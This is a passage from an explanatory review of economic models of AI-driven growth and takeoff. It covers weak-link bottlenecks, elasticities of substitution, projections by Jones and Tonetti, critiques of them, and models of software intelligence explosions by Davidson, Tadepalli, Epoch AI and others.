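| Machines' lead over labour, initial growth per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
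| Initial income growth | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later income growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Outcome | Income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend | Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Each speed has three versions: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3% of the tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slow projection, the three versions are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Growth then explodes if machines do everything, but falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve, if 3% of tasks always need people. Data from the next few decades could therefore look the same whether or not an explosion was coming.

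If the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth in the slow projection eventually approaches 19% a year. This long-run rate is less robust than the projection's gradual start, because it is sensitive to a measure of feedback, similar to γ, that Jones and Tonetti calculate as 0.95. With population growing at 1% a year, a value of 0.90 would give long-run growth of 9%, and any value above one would give an explosion.

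The 2060 date in the fast projection also depends on when faster growth begins. The projection starts in 2020 with growth at about twice the actual rate, so 2060 means forty years after machines throughout the economy begin to improve as they have in the computer industry. If that change has not yet happened, the date will be correspondingly later.

The slow projection adds only half a percentage point to income growth by 2075, which is less than one estimate for the near term. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the following decade.

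### Critics of the projections

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as an account of past automation but doubts that it captures what is new about AI. In the model, one stock of ideas improves machines at every task, but Coey argues that companies would aim their research at bottlenecks, because removing those would bring the largest profits. The model also has no way for AI research to improve AI faster than it improves other machines. And each task in the model uses either people or machines, so a machine can't make a nurse better at a task that still needs a nurse.

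The last two points seem the most damaging. Jones and Tonetti relied on introspection to set labour's improvement at 0.5% a year, a figure chosen to be consistent with the low baseline growth in their data. If AI helps people with the tasks they keep, labour could improve much faster, and its rate of improvement limits growth when some tasks always need people. Directing research at bottlenecks would also help, but less where a task is slow to automate because it is technically difficult, since money to solve it has already been available.

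Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" as a third input, which society could produce much faster than human workers. The model already treats AI as capital that fully replaces labour at the tasks it can do, so adding this input would not by itself remove the weak links. It would matter if digital workers could do tasks that other capital can't, or if their numbers grew much faster than the capital stock. The March version comes closest to addressing this in its fast projection, where all machines improve faster but there is still a single stock of ideas.

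Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes the pace more directly. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will keep doing some tasks, such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for a confused patient at night, for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. The fastest projection that the July critique attributes to Jones reaches 13%, higher than in the March version.

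The case for a faster pace is that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, as measured by the research organisation METR, and that robotics is progressing. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they contain little of this progress. But METR does not measure physical work, and the claim that the trend extends to it is a prediction. Bayesian Investor sees robot hardware as an ordinary engineering problem and thinks the software mainly needs more data and computing power. If that is right, the model itself produces much faster growth, as the critique points out. The disagreement is then mostly about when robots will be able to do general physical work, and a century of data on automation cannot settle that.

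However, Bayesian Investor goes too far in saying that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. Bayesian Investor also expects limits such as energy to remain after 2030, and the elasticity would then determine how strongly a shortage of energy holds back everything else.

### Bottlenecks within research

Weak links could also slow research. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. Progress depends on how many of the research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

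Machines and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research spending. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, and the elasticity is one half. The laboratory no longer needs to spend anything on those tasks, so it can hire 1.5 times as many researchers. The tasks also stop slowing the rest of the work, which multiplies progress by another 1.5. Research becomes 2.25 times as fast. If AI can improve only half of the non-labour tasks, because the rest involve things like telescopes and buildings, research becomes only 1.44 times as fast.

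Having machines take over more human tasks has a much larger effect. If infinitely capable machines did a quarter of researchers' current tasks, progress would be four times as fast, and if they did 90%, it would be 225 times as fast. Jones defines AI as "transformative" if it makes progress ten times as fast. That requires machines to take over at least about half of the human research tasks, however intelligent the machines are. If they take over 80%, they need to be only about ten times as productive as today's research machines to reach that speed.

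The threshold therefore allows a large acceleration without full automation. Jones expects the results to differ greatly between fields. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so AI could speed them up enormously. Drug development and particle physics also need experiments, so AI might speed them up less. If ideas get harder to find, part of the initial gain also fades as a field advances.

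The elasticity of one half comes from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated elasticities separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found bottlenecks in every field, and one half is roughly the median value. But they measured how the contributions of different people combine, and contributions from people and machines may combine differently. Jones also points out that a computer can run in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economists do not understand the economy millions of times better.

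### Slower benefits, faster risks

Charles Jones makes a similar point in the essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Growth therefore cannot rise much until machines do the vast majority of the tasks that limit output.

The essay also concludes that weak links may speed up the risks from AI even as they slow the benefits. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes its example of a weak link, the space shuttle *Challenger*. One failed seal was enough to destroy the shuttle in 1986, however good the other parts were. Similarly, someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

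In the task model, a loss of output in a few tasks can reduce total output far more than a gain in the same tasks would raise it. In an economy with ρ = −1 where all tasks start with equal output, total output rises by 1% if 1% of the tasks become a hundred times more productive. If those tasks instead fall to a hundredth of their original output, total output falls by half. This calculation assumes that nobody can repair the damage or move workers and machines to the affected tasks, so it describes the immediate effect of an attack better than the lasting effect.

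## How have forecasters of AI takeoff used the models?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from matching people to far exceeding them. Forecasters who study its speed rely on three ideas that Aghion, Jones and Jones brought together: machines take over research task by task, ideas get harder to find, and the tasks left to people limit overall progress. The forecasters have also adapted the models by treating AI software as a research sector of its own, separate from chips and the rest of the economy, and by replacing capital with computing power. They let the pace of automation depend on how much AI has improved, whereas Aghion, Jones and Jones assumed a pace.

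### From explosive growth to takeoff

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. The main argument relies on a feedback loop from older growth theory. For thousands of years, more ideas meant more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up. After about 1880, richer people had fewer children, which broke the loop. AI that substitutes well for labour could restore it, because extra output would pay for extra AI systems. The report includes Aghion, Jones and Jones's weak-link argument among the objections. Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones commented on the report. Davidson concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain.

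Davidson's 2023 takeoff model focused on the speed of the transition and made automation depend on the computing power behind AI. It also treated tasks as poor substitutes for one another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) places it among models that set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour.

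Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, credit Aghion and colleagues with showing how nearly complete automation can go together with limited growth. They then use the same kind of production function to argue that bottlenecks still leave room for an enormous gain. Suppose people keep a share f of the tasks, machines supply unlimited amounts of everything else, and all the economy's other inputs move to the tasks that remain. Output then rises by a factor of

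(1/f)^(1/(1−e))

where e is the elasticity of substitution. With f at 10% and e at one half, output rises 100-fold.

This gain happens only once, so its effect on growth depends on how long automation takes. A 100-fold increase spread over ten years means growth of 58% a year. Growth is still above 30% a year if the increase takes 17 years, but below 10% if it takes 50.

Erdil and Besiroglu thought an elasticity below about one third would block massive gains, but their own formula gives large gains below that level. The gain is 27-fold at Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, and tenfold even at zero, because ten times the inputs go into each remaining task. The assumption of unlimited machine output is more doubtful. By their estimate, all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. They also had little evidence on how small f would become.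 They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

The research organisation Epoch AI built a full simulation of this process, described in *GATE* (2025). Investment in chips, data centres and research raises "effective compute", which is physical computing power adjusted for the efficiency of software. More effective compute for training lets AI do more kinds of task, and more for running AI supplies more digital workers to do them. Automation raises output, and some of the output pays for more chips and research. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, which is below 1, so the model includes bottlenecks.

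The results are extreme. In the default scenario, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, according to the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, fifty times the commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that could go to AI under full automation.

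These figures describe what an ideal planner would do. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much computing power each task takes to automate, whereas real investors have to guess. Optional settings add uncertainty and let the planner undervalue research, both of which slow investment. GATE also assumes that AI can replace people at every task without robots or other equipment, which Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges makes some predictions unrealistic. However, GATE leaves out improvements in technologies other than AI, which lowers its growth predictions. GATE is therefore more useful for showing that an elasticity of 0.61 does not by itself prevent very fast growth than for predicting growth in a particular year.

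### A network of research sectors

The simplest takeoff models consider software alone. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, starts from AI that can do all AI research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. With computing power fixed, the chapter's idea production function becomes

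New technology per year = A^φ · A^λ

where A is now the efficiency of AI software and λ measures the effect of adding researchers. Progress accelerates if λ/(1−φ) is above one. The chapter's second example has the same structure, except that there better technology first had to pay for new machines, and here it creates more researchers directly.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend this to many sectors whose research affects one another. One feedback loop is technological, because better software helps to design chips and better chips run more software research. The other is economic, because higher output finances more research in every sector. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

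A version with two sectors shows how this can happen even if neither sector could explode alone. Let r₁ be the strength of software's own loop, meaning the percentage by which a 1% improvement in software raises the level of software that research can sustain at the same growth rate. Let r₂ be the same for all other technology. Let x be the effect of a 1% improvement in software on the other sector, and y the effect in the opposite direction. If r₁ and r₂ are both below one, growth explodes when

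x · y > (1 − r₁) · (1 − r₂)

Suppose r₁ is 0.9, r₂ is 0.2, and x and y are both 0.3. The left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.08, so growth explodes. If r₁, software's own loop, were only 0.5, the right side would be 0.4 and growth would not explode. With more sectors, the effects form a matrix, and growth explodes if the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds one.

Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to recent trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. Such a small share can matter because the feedback loop in software research may already be close to producing a singularity, so that a small contribution from other sectors is enough to cause one.

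### Why bottlenecks need not stop the loop

If research tasks are essential and AI automates only 5% of them, it has little effect on research outside software. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, unlimited AI labour on that 5% makes research only 11% more productive, even with people concentrating on the other 95%. Davidson and colleagues therefore say that their result survives bottlenecks on the condition that the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

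Tadepalli's paper, from October 2026, shows how fast is enough in the case of AI research. It takes the task model directly from Aghion and colleagues, with a fixed stock of computing power in place of capital and a fixed number of human researchers. AI never does every task, but each 1% improvement in AI technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ% (mu). It also raises the amount of work that a unit of computing power does on automated tasks by η% (eta). Because ideas get harder to find, research effort must rise by (1−φ)/λ% to keep technology growing at the same rate. An explosion requires both

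η > (1−φ)/λ

and

μ/(1−e) > (1−φ)/λ

The first condition concerns efficiency. If it fails, AI can do ever more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, which is the dilution of capital from the original model. The second concerns what Tadepalli calls capability. If it fails, automated researchers become plentiful, but the remaining human tasks hold them back. If each doubling of technology requires a doubling of research effort, then with an elasticity of one half, the human share must shrink by more than 29% per doubling of technology. With an elasticity of 0.3, it must shrink by more than 38%. Stronger bottlenecks therefore require faster automation, but sufficiently fast automation can still meet the condition.

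Tadepalli estimates efficiency by comparing two growth rates. AI's output per unit of computing power has risen about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. Efficiency has therefore doubled 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort, barely above the threshold of one. Other estimates of the returns to software research range from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models. The figure also depends on how Tadepalli pooled the evidence. The only direct measure of the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance would give about 1.36 on its own. Because that measure comes from a few open models over a short period, Tadepalli combined it with three estimates based on training.

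The estimate for capability is 3.45, which appears to be well above its threshold. It is based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software. Tadepalli infers from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work people still do.

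That inference is hard to believe in full. With the contribution of growing computing power included, it means that AI automates 92% of the remaining research work every year, which would leave people almost nothing to do after a few years. Length is probably not the only thing that makes research tasks hard. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that even an infinite METR score would show only perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task METR tests. An AI with that score might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

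Tadepalli also drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and an explosion occurred in 49% of draws. Tadepalli does not offer this as a probability because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of draws, and knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. But human tasks could be the tighter constraint if the capability estimate is too high.

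### Computing power

Tadepalli's calculation covers only the computing power that runs automated researchers. AI companies also need computing power to train new models and run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats each of these uses as a possible bottleneck, depending on how well AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

The effect of a shortage of experiments depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments. Suppose the two contribute equally to progress and the elasticity is one half. If computing power stays fixed, even an infinite number of researchers would only double research output. But if the elasticity is well above one, a shortage of experiments hardly matters, because researchers can think harder about which ones to run.

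The data do not settle which is right. Tadepalli reports that Whitfill and Wu's estimates range from almost no substitution to easy substitution. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an experiment. AI companies have far more computing power than they used to, but their largest training runs have grown as well. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to those runs, companies can run far fewer additional experiments than their spending on chips suggests. The September 2026 review *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* finds that in this case the limited data rule out an explosion driven by software alone, but adds that nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way. The review still considers a software explosion consistent with the existing evidence, and reports that AI's productivity gains in AI research are below the necessary threshold but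 probably approaching it.

A shortage of chips is less of an obstacle in Davidson and colleagues' network model than in models of software alone, because hardware can improve and higher output can pay for more chips. But factories take time to build, so these effects make an eventual explosion more likely without making it equally fast.

### How much research can happen at once?

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) questions an assumption that all these models share. The models allow for some duplication of effort, but they still assume that enough researchers could make progress as fast as one likes. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps must wait for others.

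Trammell therefore sets effective research effort to the number of available researchers or the number that current tools can coordinate, whichever is smaller. If tools for dividing up work improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual results still hold. If they improve more slowly but still faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

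Unlike human researchers, AIs doing research can start with identical knowledge and share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large jump in how many can work together, and still thinks an explosion is probable. But nobody has measured how quickly the limit on that number rises afterwards. Trammell suggests giving the same well-defined problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents and seeing when additional agents stop helping.

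Ord raised a related problem in August 2026. The equations of Aghion and colleagues, like most models of takeoff, assume that every improvement feeds back into research instantly, but an AI has to be designed and trained before it can help build the next one. If that cycle cannot become arbitrarily short, a singularity is impossible, however much each cycle improves the AI.

In an old example by Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, speed instead ends up growing 16-fold every year. That is still very fast, so Ord's argument does little to show that takeoff would be gradual. It does mean that the six-year singularity is better read as a date by which growth would have become extremely fast. In models of this kind,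 most of the acceleration comes near the end, when delays between one AI and the next matter most.

### Why the fast and slow forecasts differ

Jones and Tonetti's slow projection is also based on tasks, bottlenecks and a feedback loop between output and research, so it differs from the fast forecasts mainly in its numbers and in which technologies improve.

| | Jones and Tonetti's slow projection | Forecasts of fast takeoff |
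|---|---|---|
| Remaining tasks automated each year | 1.7% in US private business since 1950 | 69% in AI research from better software alone, on Tadepalli's estimates |
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.3 | Usually 0.5 to 0.67 |
| Returns to research, λ/(1−φ) | 0.33 for the whole economy | About 1.07 for AI software |
| What research improves | One stock of ideas improves all machines | Software has its own research loop, which spills over to other sectors |

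The elasticity matters less than the speed of automation. In the steady-growth model, at the historical pace of automation, replacing Jones and Tonetti's elasticity with GATE's 0.61 would raise the yearly gain in labour's effectiveness from 2.4% to 4.4%, far short of explosive growth. Automation many times faster would greatly increase growth at either elasticity.

The returns to research are just as important. They are low in the economy as a whole but may be higher in AI software, a difference that Jones and Tonetti's model can't represent because it has a single stock of ideas.

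But explosive growth in software would not by itself cause explosive growth in the whole economy, because software is only a small part of output. The fast forecast therefore depends on automation spreading well beyond software and continuing to spread. Davidson and colleagues also assume that AI does all software research from the start, whereas Jones and Tonetti project future automation from past rates. Their results are compatible if automation outside AI research remains slow. If AI research soon produces machines that can take over most other work, including physical work, past rates will be a poor guide to future automation.
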